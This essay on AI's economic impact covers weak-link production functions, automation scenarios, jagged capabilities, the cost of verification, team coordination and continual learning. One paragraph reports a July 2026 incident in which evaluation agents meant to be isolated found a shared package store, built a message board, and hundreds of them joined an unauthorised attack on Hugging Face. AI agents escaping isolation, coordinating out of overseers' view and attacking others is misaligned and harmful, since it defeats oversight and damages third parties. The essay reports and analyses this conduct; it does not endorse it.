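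In *AI and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Chad Jones (2026) gives computers as an example. A desktop computer has about 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide which calculations are worth doing. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines and the internet arrived. Jones thinks AI could well raise that rate, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. In an earlier paper, Aghion, Jones and Jones connected the idea to William Baumol's "cost disease", in which services that are hard to make more productive, such as live music, become relatively expensive as everything else gets cheaper.

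### The production function

Economists usually model weak links with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. It turns the amount of work on each task into total output:

Y = (Σ αᵢ · Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i and αᵢ is the weight of that task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. If the price of one task falls by 1% relative to the rest, buyers use about σ% more of it relative to the rest. At σ = 0.5, if the price halves, buyers use only about 41% more of the task, so they spend less on it than before. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. If σ is 1 or above, an unlimited supply of even one task would make total output unlimited.

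To find out how much machines could add, divide the tasks into those that machines take over (A) and the rest (B), with weights a and b. Write r for (σ−1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below 1. Then

Y^r = a·A^r + b·B^r

In a competitive market, the tasks in A receive a share of all spending equal to s = a·A^r / Y^r, and the tasks in B receive 1 − s = b·B^r / Y^r. Now let A grow without limit while B stays the same. Because r is negative, A^r shrinks to zero. The new output, Y′, therefore satisfies Y′^r = b·B^r = (1 − s)·Y^r, and raising both sides to the power 1/r gives

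Y′ / Y = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is one half, the exponent is −1 and output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). The middle columns of the table show the increase in output, as a factor, for several shares and elasticities. The last two columns show the result if people whose tasks are automated move to the remaining tasks.

| Share s in unlimited supply | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.8, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.8, workers move |
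|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.17 | 1.43 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 16 | 4 | 32 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 | 100,000 |

Automating a small share of output adds little at any of these elasticities. For large shares, the gain depends far more on σ than on how good the machines are, since every cell already assumes unlimited machine output. With half of all output in unlimited supply, the economy grows by about a third at σ = 0.3 and to 16 times its size at σ = 0.8. The largest numbers are not forecasts, because they assume that σ stays the same while one input becomes many thousands of times more plentiful, and economists have only been able to estimate σ from much smaller changes.

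The last two columns assume a simple case in which labour is the only input and workers who move to new tasks are as productive as those already doing them. The labour on each remaining task then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s), so the total gain becomes (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ)). At σ = 0.5, this is the square of the original factor.

Many of the remaining tasks also use machines and buildings, whose supply does not grow when workers change jobs. Suppose that a third of output comes from cognitive work, a third from other labour and a third from capital, and that cognitive work becomes unlimited. At σ = 0.3, the formula gives a gain of 19% if nobody moves. If all the cognitive workers move to the other labour tasks and do them equally well, while capital stays fixed, the gain is much larger but still limited, at about 48%.

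### Amdahl's law and the human share

Computer engineers know a version of this formula as Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, considered how much faster a program would run if only part of it could use several processors at once. If a share p of the running time becomes k times faster, the whole program runs 1/((1 − p) + p/k) times as fast. The production function reduces to this expression, with s in place of p, when σ = 0.5 and nobody moves. Making 90% of the work ten times faster makes the whole only 5.3 times faster, and even making that 90% infinitely fast would make the whole only ten times faster.

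Amdahl's law also applies to a single worker who has to do tasks in fixed proportions. Suppose a consultant spends half her time interviewing clients and half writing a report on each interview. If an AI writes the reports instantly and they need no checking, she can see twice as many clients. She gains even though the tasks can't substitute for each other at all (σ is zero), because she can spend the time she saves on more interviews.

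For knowledge work, the limit therefore depends on the share that must stay human. If that share is 20%, people can get at most five times as much done. At 5% the limit is 20 times, and at 1% it is 100 times. Nobody has measured this share. Anthropic's estimate that choosing research problems takes a single-digit percentage of the work would put the limit somewhere between 11 and 100 times, a range wide enough to fit very different views about AI. Records of how people spend their time now are also an unreliable guide, because a minor task can become the bottleneck once machines do the rest, as code review has at Anthropic. A later model may take over the review too, which would raise the limit again.

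### Jones and Tonetti on past and future automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, used this production function to estimate how much of past American growth came from automation. They asked Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for searching and summarising literature, to list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

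Total factor productivity, which measures the growth in output that more workers and more capital do not explain, rose by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines improved at the tasks they already did at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had kept using machines only for the tasks machines did in 1950, productivity growth would have been at least 87% lower.

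In one model of automation, automating a task doesn't raise growth at first. A firm switches to a machine when it costs the same as a worker, so the switch initially saves no money. The gain comes later, because the machine improves faster than the worker would have. But progress on a fixed set of tasks has less and less effect, since those tasks become cheaper and take up a shrinking share of spending. Growth continues because machines take over more tasks.

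The 87% depends heavily on the AI tool's assessment of what machines did. If the true rate of automation were only half as high, the machines' minimum advantage would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the method would no longer show that automation drove growth. The paper is also still a draft. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

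Jones and Tonetti have somewhat better evidence for a low σ. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3, and they treat these estimates as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks. They also note that computers' share of US income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% although computing power grew enormously, as one would expect if σ is below 1. During the late 1990s, however, the share rose from 3.7%, so new uses for a technology can for a time outweigh its falling price.

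Their best-known example is infinite software. Software makes up about 2% of US gross domestic product (GDP). If machines did everything the software industry now does, in unlimited quantity, GDP would rise by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3. A spectacular ability can therefore have a small effect. But the calculation includes only the industry's existing tasks and not, for example, the work of programmers in banks. It also excludes the possibility that unlimited software would help automate other work, which would increase s.

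Jones and Tonetti's simulations do include this kind of feedback. New ideas make machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and some of those tasks help produce new ideas. They ran two main versions:

- If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth. Jones and Tonetti had put this at 19% in their January draft.
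- If machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is much faster. Jones gave the most recent figures in a talk in May 2026, with growth of 4.7% at the start, 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. The March draft had growth just under 10% in 2040.

The fast version starts with a growth rate more than twice the actual US rate, so it describes a hypothetical economy. In the March draft, its income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks remain human forever, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. In the slow version, though, the futures with and without permanently human tasks would be indistinguishable for the next 75 years. For the coming decades, how fast machines take over ordinary tasks matters more than whether a few tasks stay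 human permanently.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) accepts Jones's conclusion that the effect on total growth may look modest for a couple of decades, but adds that AI could still cause major changes, for instance by speeding up medical research. A capped gain can also be very large. If machines did 95% of all tasks without limit, output would rise 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3, even if nobody changed jobs, which is more than the world economy grew in the 80 years from 1760.

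### A scenario with growth of 15% a year

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reaches much higher numbers with a similar production function. Jones is the same Chad Jones, so the difference does not come from rival schools of economics. The paper, which the Anthropic Institute published in September, describes three scenarios up to 2030 without treating them as predictions or assigning them probabilities.

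| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Share of human tasks AI could do | Share of those cases where people use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | 20% | 20% |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | 30% | 40% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | 50% | 60% |

In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30% of the work that people did before AI, measured by wages. All of this work is cognitive, and it makes up almost half of the cognitive work people did. GDP grows by 15% a year by 2030, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

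The assumption that does most to separate this scenario from Jones and Tonetti's simulations is the speed of automation. Korinek and colleagues put AI's share of human tasks at 1.4% in mid-2026, so the extreme scenario requires it to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years. They choose this path themselves, and the model calculates its consequences. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the pace comes from historical data. At the average rate since 1950, machines would take over about 6% of the remaining human tasks in the same period, and even at the computer industry's rate they would take over only about 13%. (The comparison is rough, because one paper weights tasks by wages and the other counts them equally.)

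The two papers also differ in how much a firm saves when it first uses a machine. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms save nothing at the moment they switch. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI makes each piece of work about 55% cheaper by 2030, before any change in the cost of labour or capital. Korinek and colleagues also set σ at 0.5 instead of 0.3, so weak links limit output less, and they assume that funding for new data centres and other equipment will arrive faster than past saving rates suggest. By their approximation, AI raises productivity by about 14% in the extreme scenario, which accounts for roughly half of the GDP gain. Additional capital, minus the output lost to unemployment, accounts for the rest.

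Faster research contributes almost nothing to the gains. The stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI, partly because physical tasks still slow research down. Korinek and colleagues leave out most ways AI research could speed up automation itself, so they regard their estimate of this effect as a likely lower bound.

The scenario is consistent with weak links. Cognitive labour earns about 37% of GDP in this model. At σ = 0.5, an unlimited supply of it would raise output by 60% with everything else fixed, so the scenario's 32% gain is well below the limit. At σ = 0.3 the limit would be 22%, and the scenario would also require extra capital and workers who changed jobs. At either value, growth of 15% a year would soon reach the limit unless machines also took over physical work, which the model leaves out. This is largely why it stops at 2030.

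Its labour market also shows why moving to the remaining tasks takes time. A software engineer cannot immediately become an electrician or a nurse, and people produce nothing while they search for work and retrain. In the extreme scenario, wages end up 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations than they would have been without AI, and 34% higher in all other occupations. People in the other occupations benefit because they do the scarce tasks.

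Few forecasters expect anything like this. In a survey for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, experts predicted growth of around 4% a year even if AI surpassed people on many cognitive and physical tasks. The experts may already have assumed that weak links limit growth, so their forecasts are not independent evidence that they do.

### Replies to the weak-link argument

One reply is that σ may be higher than economists assume, especially over long periods. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that remote work substitutes for on-site work with an elasticity far above 1, in which case a huge supply of remote AI workers could raise total output enormously. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* objects that an average for the whole economy cannot show whether a bottleneck exists. For example, video calls may have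 replaced many visits to the doctor, but that isn't evidence that they could replace surgery. The tasks that were easiest to replace were probably replaced first, so past substitution may make the remaining tasks look more replaceable than they are.

People find more ways to substitute when they have more time. Jones and Tonetti agree that the elasticity between capital and labour is higher once firms can automate additional tasks. But their model already includes this automation, so raising σ to account for it would count it twice. A long-run σ closer to 1 would need another cause, such as customers giving up services that remain expensive.

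Firms might also reorganise production so that they no longer need the weak link. Jones and Tonetti allow for new methods of doing a task, such as tilling soil with an ox and plough instead of by hand, and later with a satellite-guided tractor. However, the list of tasks in their model is fixed, so firms cannot make a task unnecessary, as real firms sometimes do. For example, a company that streams films needs nobody to stack discs on a shelf. This is a serious omission in a model of the next fifty years, though reorganising production helps less where the human task is what the customer wants. A new business process would not remove the need to care for an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, an example Jones and Tonetti mention.

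Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's mathematics, including an elasticity of only 0.2, but disputes the speed. Their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. Bayesian Investor expects robots to do general physical labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The remaining weak links would then be things like energy, and the elasticity between human and machine tasks would no longer matter.

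The main evidence for this timetable is METR's finding that AI can complete longer and longer tasks. METR's headline figures come from software work, and Bayesian Investor simply asserts that the trend carries over to physical tasks. The prediction also depends on robot software that learns about as well as people do. Anyone who thinks AI could transform the economy without human-like learning therefore can't use this reply, because it removes the weak links by assuming that machines will learn that way.

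## Uneven capabilities and whether teams can make up for them

Firms often don't know which tasks a language model can do and which to leave to people, though the weak-link argument relies on this division being known. A model may do one task very well and fail at another that looks just as easy, a pattern researchers call a jagged capability profile. If AI is to transform the economy without human-like generality, people have to find out where it fails, and other people or systems have to do the work it does badly.

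### The consultant experiment

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and his co-authors ran the best-known experiment on this problem with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They released the results in 2023, and a peer-reviewed journal published them in March 2026. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), the researchers first measured how well each consultant worked without help, then randomly assigned each one to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a brief overview of how to write prompts.

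Some of the consultants' tasks involved inventing a product and planning its launch. On these tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that human graders rated about 32% higher. Consultants who scored in the bottom half of the initial assessment improved by 31%, compared with 11% for those in the top half.

The results were different for a brand strategy case, in which the consultants had to reconcile a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. Without AI, they reached the right answer 84.5% of the time. With GPT-4 this fell to 70.6%, and with GPT-4 and the overview to 60%. GPT-4 had processed the numbers correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews, and the consultants tended to trust its analysis.

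The researchers deliberately chose a case that GPT-4 could not handle, so the experiment does not show how often such failures occur in ordinary work. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a current model might well solve the case. The consultants' behaviour is more likely to stay relevant. They were experienced, had an incentive to do well and were working on something close to their daily job, yet they did worse with GPT-4 than without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) calls the skill they needed "frontier recognition", which means knowing which parts of a task to delegate, which to redo independently and which to send to an expert.

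### Strengths and gaps in 2026

Andrej Karpathy coined the term "jagged intelligence" in 2024, according to The Indian Express. He wrote that AI systems do some things extremely well by human standards but fail catastrophically at others, and that it isn't always obvious which is which. He thought that people's knowledge and problem-solving abilities, by contrast, mostly improve together from birth to adulthood. Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, added that human intelligence is also jagged, in its own way. But people have a lifetime's experience of other people's weaknesses, so we can safely assume that a colleague who can restructure a large program can also plan a trip to the car wash.

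In a talk, Karpathy (2026) showed why that assumption fails for machines. He said that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 could restructure a codebase of 100,000 lines or find previously unknown security holes. Yet when asked whether to drive or walk to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car, leading models recommend walking because it is so close.

Models also make strange mistakes in coding, their strongest field. Karpathy had a coding agent build an app in which customers log in with a Google account and buy credits through Stripe, a payment service. The agent matched purchases to customers by e-mail address, so anyone who used different addresses for Google and Stripe would have paid without receiving the credits.

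This unevenness is compatible with the high correlations Zhu found between benchmarks, because those correlations compare models with one another, not with people.

### Why the profile is uneven

Models' capabilities are uneven partly because of what their training data cover. The internet has much more about what people do on computers than about the physical world. Karpathy gives chess as an example of how much the choice of data matters. Models improved a lot at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He believes, from something he remembers reading online, that someone at OpenAI had added a huge amount of chess data, though many people took the improvement for general progress.

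What language models do well also depends partly on whether answers can be checked automatically. Karpathy argues that these models can easily automate tasks whose results can be verified, whereas conventional software can easily automate tasks that a programmer can specify. When a program can check the answer, the reward is hard to game, so developers can continue reinforcement learning for much longer than with human ratings. Karpathy attributes most of the progress in 2025 to this kind of training. As a result, the models are strongest in mathematics, code and related fields.

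But checkability does not fully explain which questions models get wrong. The car-wash question has an obvious right answer, and so does counting the letter r in "strawberry", which models also got wrong. Karpathy still finds the pattern puzzling, and his best guess is that it depends on both what is verifiable and what "labs care" about. Companies build practice tasks for work that customers will pay for and for skills that benchmarks test, and these do not include advice on getting to a car wash.

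How long the gaps last depends on which explanation is right. If most gaps reflect developers' priorities, a company can close one soon after deciding to. If they reflect a lack of automatic checks, they should last longest in work where success is a matter of judgement or becomes clear only after years. Karpathy thinks developers can make almost everything verifiable to some extent, for example by having a panel of language models grade writing. François Chollet, who is less hopeful, told The Indian Express that AI has "a lot of different skills" and no general intelligence. If he is right, closing one gap may do little to close the next.

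### Whether the gaps are closing

Some gaps have closed very quickly. In March 2026, Chollet released ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions. Untrained people could solve all of them, while the best AI system scored below 1%. By September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software. The same model scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, so an apparent gap in a model's abilities can be partly due to the software it runs with.

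Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this rise came from a general ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles and how much from practice on similar ones. Karpathy had warned in 2025 that companies inevitably build training tasks close to well-known benchmarks. If that happened here, the model might still struggle with other kinds of unfamiliar problems.

Other gaps seem to shift from one question to another. Karpathy thinks developers have patched the strawberry question, but the car-wash question has replaced it as a favourite example. Developers may have patched that one too by now. Correcting one well-known mistake doesn't necessarily remove its cause, so users keep finding new mistakes.

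Broader weaknesses have lasted longer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (July 2026) concludes that leading systems have broadly overtaken human experts on bounded, well-specified tasks with results that someone can evaluate, but that humans still have an advantage in reliability over long tasks, genuine novelty, calibrated confidence, efficient learning and physical work. GPT-6 Astra, released later, may have narrowed some of these gaps. But they affect whole classes of work, so they are much harder to fix than failures on trick questions.

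### The cost of checking

A firm can plan around a gap in a machine's abilities if it knows where the gap is. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, and a machine does it instantly but gets 5% of cases wrong. If the firm knew in advance which cases those were, it could give them to people and leave the rest to the machine. Each task would then take an average of 3 minutes of human time, so the firm could complete 20 times as many tasks with the same staff.

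If nobody can predict which tasks the model will fail, someone has to check every result. If each check takes 20 minutes and catches every error, a task takes a person 23 minutes on average, including time spent redoing failed cases, so people complete only 2.6 times as many tasks. Reducing the error rate from 5% to 1% only lowers the average to 20.6 minutes, because every result still needs a 20-minute check. The gain is large when checks become much faster or the firm trusts the machine enough to stop checking.

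In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) base a theory of the whole economy on this difference. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and on how long mistakes take to show up. They think this explains why the first popular uses of generative AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge within seconds. As agents take on longer and riskier work, competition will push companies to use unverified results, and hidden errors will build up.

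Software can easily do some of the checking, such as running a program's tests or confirming a formal proof. But developers can also train models with automatic rewards in programming and formal mathematics, so easy checks are most available where the models are already strong. Elsewhere, a company could have a second model review the first one's work. Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence, because both models may miss the same errors.

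Human checkers also make mistakes, as when the consultants accepted GPT-4's wrong answer. Catalini and colleagues expect skilled checkers to become scarcer, because people acquire expertise through the junior work that AI is taking over. Some evidence from education supports this worry. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* describes an experiment by Bastani and co-authors in which unrestricted access to GPT improved students' performance during practice but could reduce their later performance without it. A tutoring version with safeguards avoided much of the harm, so the loss of skill depends partly on how people use the AI.

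Another option is to pay for a more accurate machine. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, examine when this is worthwhile for 420 image-recognition tasks. They find that good accuracy can be fairly cheap but near-perfect accuracy is disproportionately expensive, so it is often cheapest for AI to do part of a task and people to do the rest. If each firm develops its own system, the work worth automating accounts for only about 11% of what firms pay people for these tasks.

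Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation will often be the long-run outcome. But they also find that automation goes further when more firms share the cost. If one AI service performs the same task for every firm, far more of the work becomes worth automating, and people keep only a small part of each automated task. A language model with millions of users is closer to this case.

### Why a team can be better than its members

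In some kinds of work, one bad part can ruin the whole. The economist Michael Kremer named his 1993 theory of such work after the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In a simple version of the theory, the expected value of a product is proportional to

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where each q is the chance that one step goes well. If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time, the product works only 60% of the time. If nine steps are perfect and the tenth succeeds half the time, it works half the time. No improvement to the other nine can make up for the bad one. But a person who can do the tenth step reliably becomes more valuable as machines perfect the rest.

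In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) use a milder version of this idea to ask when AI would transform the economy. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Legg also co-wrote the definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. They argue that tests of single agents miss something important because most economic production happens in firms, which combine many agents.

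Their main example has coders, with a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers, with a skill of 1 at coding and 9 at writing. A firm needs both skills. Its competence, L, is the harmonic mean of its workers' average skills, a type of average that a low value pulls down sharply:

L = 2 / (1/average coding skill + 1/average writing skill)

A coder working alone has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. In a team with equal numbers of each, the average skill at each task is 5, so the team's competence is also 5. The team is almost three times as competent as any of its members, even though no member's skills have improved. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence".

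A team made up of copies of one AI model with skills of 9 and 1 has average skills of 9 and 1 however many copies it has, so its competence stays at 1.8. A more balanced model, with a skill of 3 at both tasks, would have a competence of 3, which is higher than that of any coder or writer working alone but lower than that of a balanced team of them. Under these assumptions, an AI can outperform the average person and still be less productive than a well-chosen group of people.

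This comparison is per worker, and copies of a model may be much cheaper than people. It also depends on whether a skill of 1 means slow work or bad work. If the model writes acceptable text slowly, a firm can have nine copies write for every copy that codes, and those ten copies would do as much of each task as one coder and one writer. But if the model writes badly, extra copies only produce more bad text. Many of the gaps that people complain about are of this second kind. For example, if a model recommends walking to the car wash to someone who wants their car washed, a thousand copies of it would make the same mistake.

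### Competence and coordination

Teams have costs as well as benefits, because their members have to divide the work, hand it over and keep each other informed. Imas and colleagues therefore treat coordination as a separate ability. More competence raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size, while better coordination lets a firm grow larger before it becomes inefficient. In their example, a firm with *m* workers produces the following output per worker:

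L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

Here L is the firm's competence and c is the average coordination of its workers. The middle factor is the gain from dividing the work, with φ set at 7/4. It rises quickly in a small firm and then levels off. The last factor combines the benefit of building on colleagues' work with the cost of paying attention to more of them. When c is below 1, the cost grows faster than the benefit, and output per worker peaks when the firm has

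m = φ/(1 − c) − 1

workers. The coders and writers have a coordination of 0.75, so their best firm size is six. A coordination of 0.9 would raise this to between 16 and 17, and 0.99 would raise it to 174. Above 1 there is no best size. Each additional worker makes the others more productive, so one giant firm can produce more cheaply than any smaller rival.

The example also includes two coordinators, who have a skill of only 1 at both tasks but a coordination of 0.97. They would come last in any test of individual ability, but adding one of them to a firm of six specialists raises its total output from about 83 to 91.

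Imas and colleagues then add AI and distinguish four regimes. Firms can sell in a large market, where demand is practically unlimited, or in a small one, where demand soon runs out.

| Regime | Abilities of the AI | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least as competent and coordinated as the average person working alone, but not better than the best person at every task | AI firms have about seven copies. All 14 people keep their jobs, but specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 |
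| Supercompetent AI | Better than everyone at both tasks, with coordination no higher than 1 | AI firms stay at about seven copies. Coordinators work with AI and earn more than specialists |
| Supercooperative AI | Coordination above 1, but not better than the best person at every task | One giant AI firm dominates the large market. Specialists keep their jobs, but some coordinators lose theirs |
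| Superintelligence | Better than everyone at both tasks and at coordination, which is above 1 | A giant AI firm supplies the large market. Specialists still work in the small one, but coordinators have no jobs |

The supercooperative case best supports the idea that AI could transform the economy without human-like generality. This AI has only modest skill at the tasks, but production costs in the large market fall towards zero as its firm grows. It would need to work well in enormous groups, which is demanding but different from needing human breadth or human-like learning.

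Large gains do not require a giant firm, however. If an AI firm works best with seven copies, people can set up many firms of seven. Total output can then grow enormously if the copies are competent and cheap and the market is large enough. Once coordination exceeds 1, size becomes an advantage and the structure of the industry changes, but an AI below that threshold could still be transformative.

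The sharpness of the threshold also depends on the model's mathematical assumptions. Imas and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is somewhat ad hoc, and they present the results as scenarios, not forecasts. Their more general model still assumes that returns to size settle into a fixed pattern as a firm becomes very large. Agents that cooperate well in groups of a hundred might get in each other's way in groups of a million, in which case firms would eventually stop growing. Imas and colleagues also expect that, in practice, regulation, competition among AI providers and limited capacity would prevent a single firm from taking over.

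### How well groups of AI agents work together

Copies of a model have some advantages over human colleagues. They share the same weights and can pass on an entire codebase or a complete record of their work, whereas people have to summarise what they know. Developers can also give every copy the same objective, while human employees have their own careers to consider. Even so, most of the evidence Imas and colleagues collect suggests that AI agents coordinate poorly.

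In a 2025 study by Cemri and co-authors, groups of language-model agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Agents worked at cross purposes, lost information when they handed over work, and failed to verify results. A 2025 study by Kim and co-authors found that adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks whose steps had to be done in order. Groups without central coordination amplified early errors by a factor of up to 17.2. Later work, including a 2026 analysis by Toby Ord, found that adding agents improved performance only about half as much as letting a single agent reason for longer.

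The 2025 studies tested models that are now old, and people also find it hard to divide a task in which every step depends on the last. But newer agents still have trouble working together. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown estimated in September 2026 that less than 10% of recent breakthroughs at the frontier came from coordination between agents. OpenAI runs thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems, but when it trains them as a group, they easily end up working independently instead of dividing the work.

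An incident in July 2026 is harder to interpret. During cybersecurity evaluations, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated discovered a shared store of software packages and used it to create a message board. They exchanged about 70,000 messages, and around 700 of them took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown because the agents organised themselves around false beliefs about how the evaluation was graded and neglected their assigned tasks. Part of the trouble was that so many agents shared the same mistaken belief. Yet the attack shows that hundreds of agents can act together without a human organiser.

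Imas and colleagues suggest that poor coordination helps explain why AI has so far had little effect on the economy despite its rapid progress. Slow adoption and the effort of checking AI output would produce the same pattern, so the small effect is not good evidence for their explanation over these others.

Some work needs little coordination. A company can give the same problem to many copies of a model separately and keep any answer that passes an automatic check. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of solving the problem, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 copies will succeed. But if the copies fail because of a gap they all share, 20 will do no better than one. Separate attempts therefore help most in mathematics and code, where programs can check the answers and the models already have the relevant skills.

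### Combining different models

A firm could combine different models instead of using copies of just one. The formal analysis by Imas and colleagues has only one type of machine, but they note that specialised AI models could also form a mosaic. If a developer trained one version with skills of 9 and 1 and another with skills of 1 and 9, equal numbers of the two would reach a competence of 5, as the people do. Unlike the people, both versions would be available in any quantity. Karnofsky's PASTA could work this way, with separate AIs that together cover all of research.

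Karpathy describes how a company might create such versions when its work lies outside what the large developers have trained for. It can build its own practice tasks and fine-tune a model on them, provided it can verify the results. This requires either automatic checks or good examples of the weak skill, and the gap may exist because these are missing. Someone also has to notice the gap before anyone can train a specialist to fill it.

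Combining existing general-purpose models is easier but probably brings smaller gains, because their weaknesses overlap. For example, the Indian Express reports that when Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer, told various chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, they advised him to walk. A single factor also explains most differences in benchmark scores, which suggests that models differ more in overall ability than in their particular strengths. If so, a weaker model will rarely do well at something a stronger one can't do. Models trained for different work could complement each other much better, but they would have to hand work to one another, which groups of agents still do badly.

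### People in the gaps

People can also supply the missing skill. In the example, a human writer and a copy of the coding model have average skills of 5 and 5, the same as a writer and a human coder. Karpathy works with coding agents in a similar way. He compares them to interns with very good recall, who fill in the details while he decides on the design and judges the result. He thinks people who are very good at directing agents work far more than ten times faster with them, but he offers no measurements.

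However, the number of people still limits what a team can produce, even though the AI can be copied without limit. Suppose that coding and writing contribute equally to output and that only people can write. By the weak-link formula, with an elasticity of one half, an unlimited supply of code would at most double output if nobody changed jobs. Larger gains would require more people writing, or machines doing some of the writing.

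People also need to know where the AI's gaps are. In the brand strategy case, most consultants could find the right answer alone, but access to GPT-4 led some of them to a wrong one. A team of people and AI can therefore do worse than the people would have done without the AI, even when they have the skill it lacks.

In the model by Imas and colleagues, how people lose their jobs to AI depends on whether they work in the same firms as the AI. In one scenario, specialists work alongside AI, and their employment falls smoothly from 4.58 workers to zero as the AI's task skills rise from 3 to about 3.3. In another, people and AI work in separate firms. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until the AI's coordination reaches about 0.85, when AI firms become cheaper and the specialists all lose their jobs at once. Stable employment in an industry therefore doesn't show that AI is still far from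 replacing its workers.

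## Learning from few examples and learning on the job

A firm that finds a gap in a machine's abilities could also try to teach it the missing skill. How much teaching this takes depends on the machine's sample efficiency, and whether the machine retains the skill depends on its capacity for continual learning.

One learner is more sample-efficient than another if it needs fewer examples or attempts to reach the same skill at a new task. If a person can sort a laboratory's slides after 20 examples and a model needs 2,000 to do it equally well, the person is 100 times as sample-efficient at that task. The result depends on what each learner already knows. A programmer learns a tenth language much faster than the first, and a model trained on most public code starts with an even bigger advantage.

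*What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a research scientist's essay, defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. This doesn't require fast learning, because a system could need a thousand corrections for each lesson and still retain what it learned.

A language model with a long prompt may pick up a pattern from a few examples, but it loses the pattern when the session ends. Software can save facts in a file for later sessions, but looking up a saved fact, such as a client's address, doesn't make an agent any better at serving the client.

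### Why lasting learning might be indispensable

Patel argued in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025) that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. He compared the way users teach language models to a music school where a student tries the saxophone once, makes a mistake and is sent away. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

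Patel's editors improved by noticing for themselves what worked for the audience, without anyone building a practice environment for each part of their job. He could imagine a model that turns a user's feedback into practice problems for itself, but he thought this would be very hard to build and might not work for every type of task.

In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel turns his complaint about practice environments into a dilemma. Either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, which would make such training pointless, or they won't, and AGI is not imminent. Even without AGI, though, skills that developers train in advance could transform the economy if enough valuable work depends on them.

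Other researchers had similar doubts about how models learn. Sutskever told Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this a very fundamental problem. A learner that generalises badly needs more examples, because it has to practise variations that a person would handle without help. In an October interview, Karpathy called the remaining problems before AGI tractable but still difficult.

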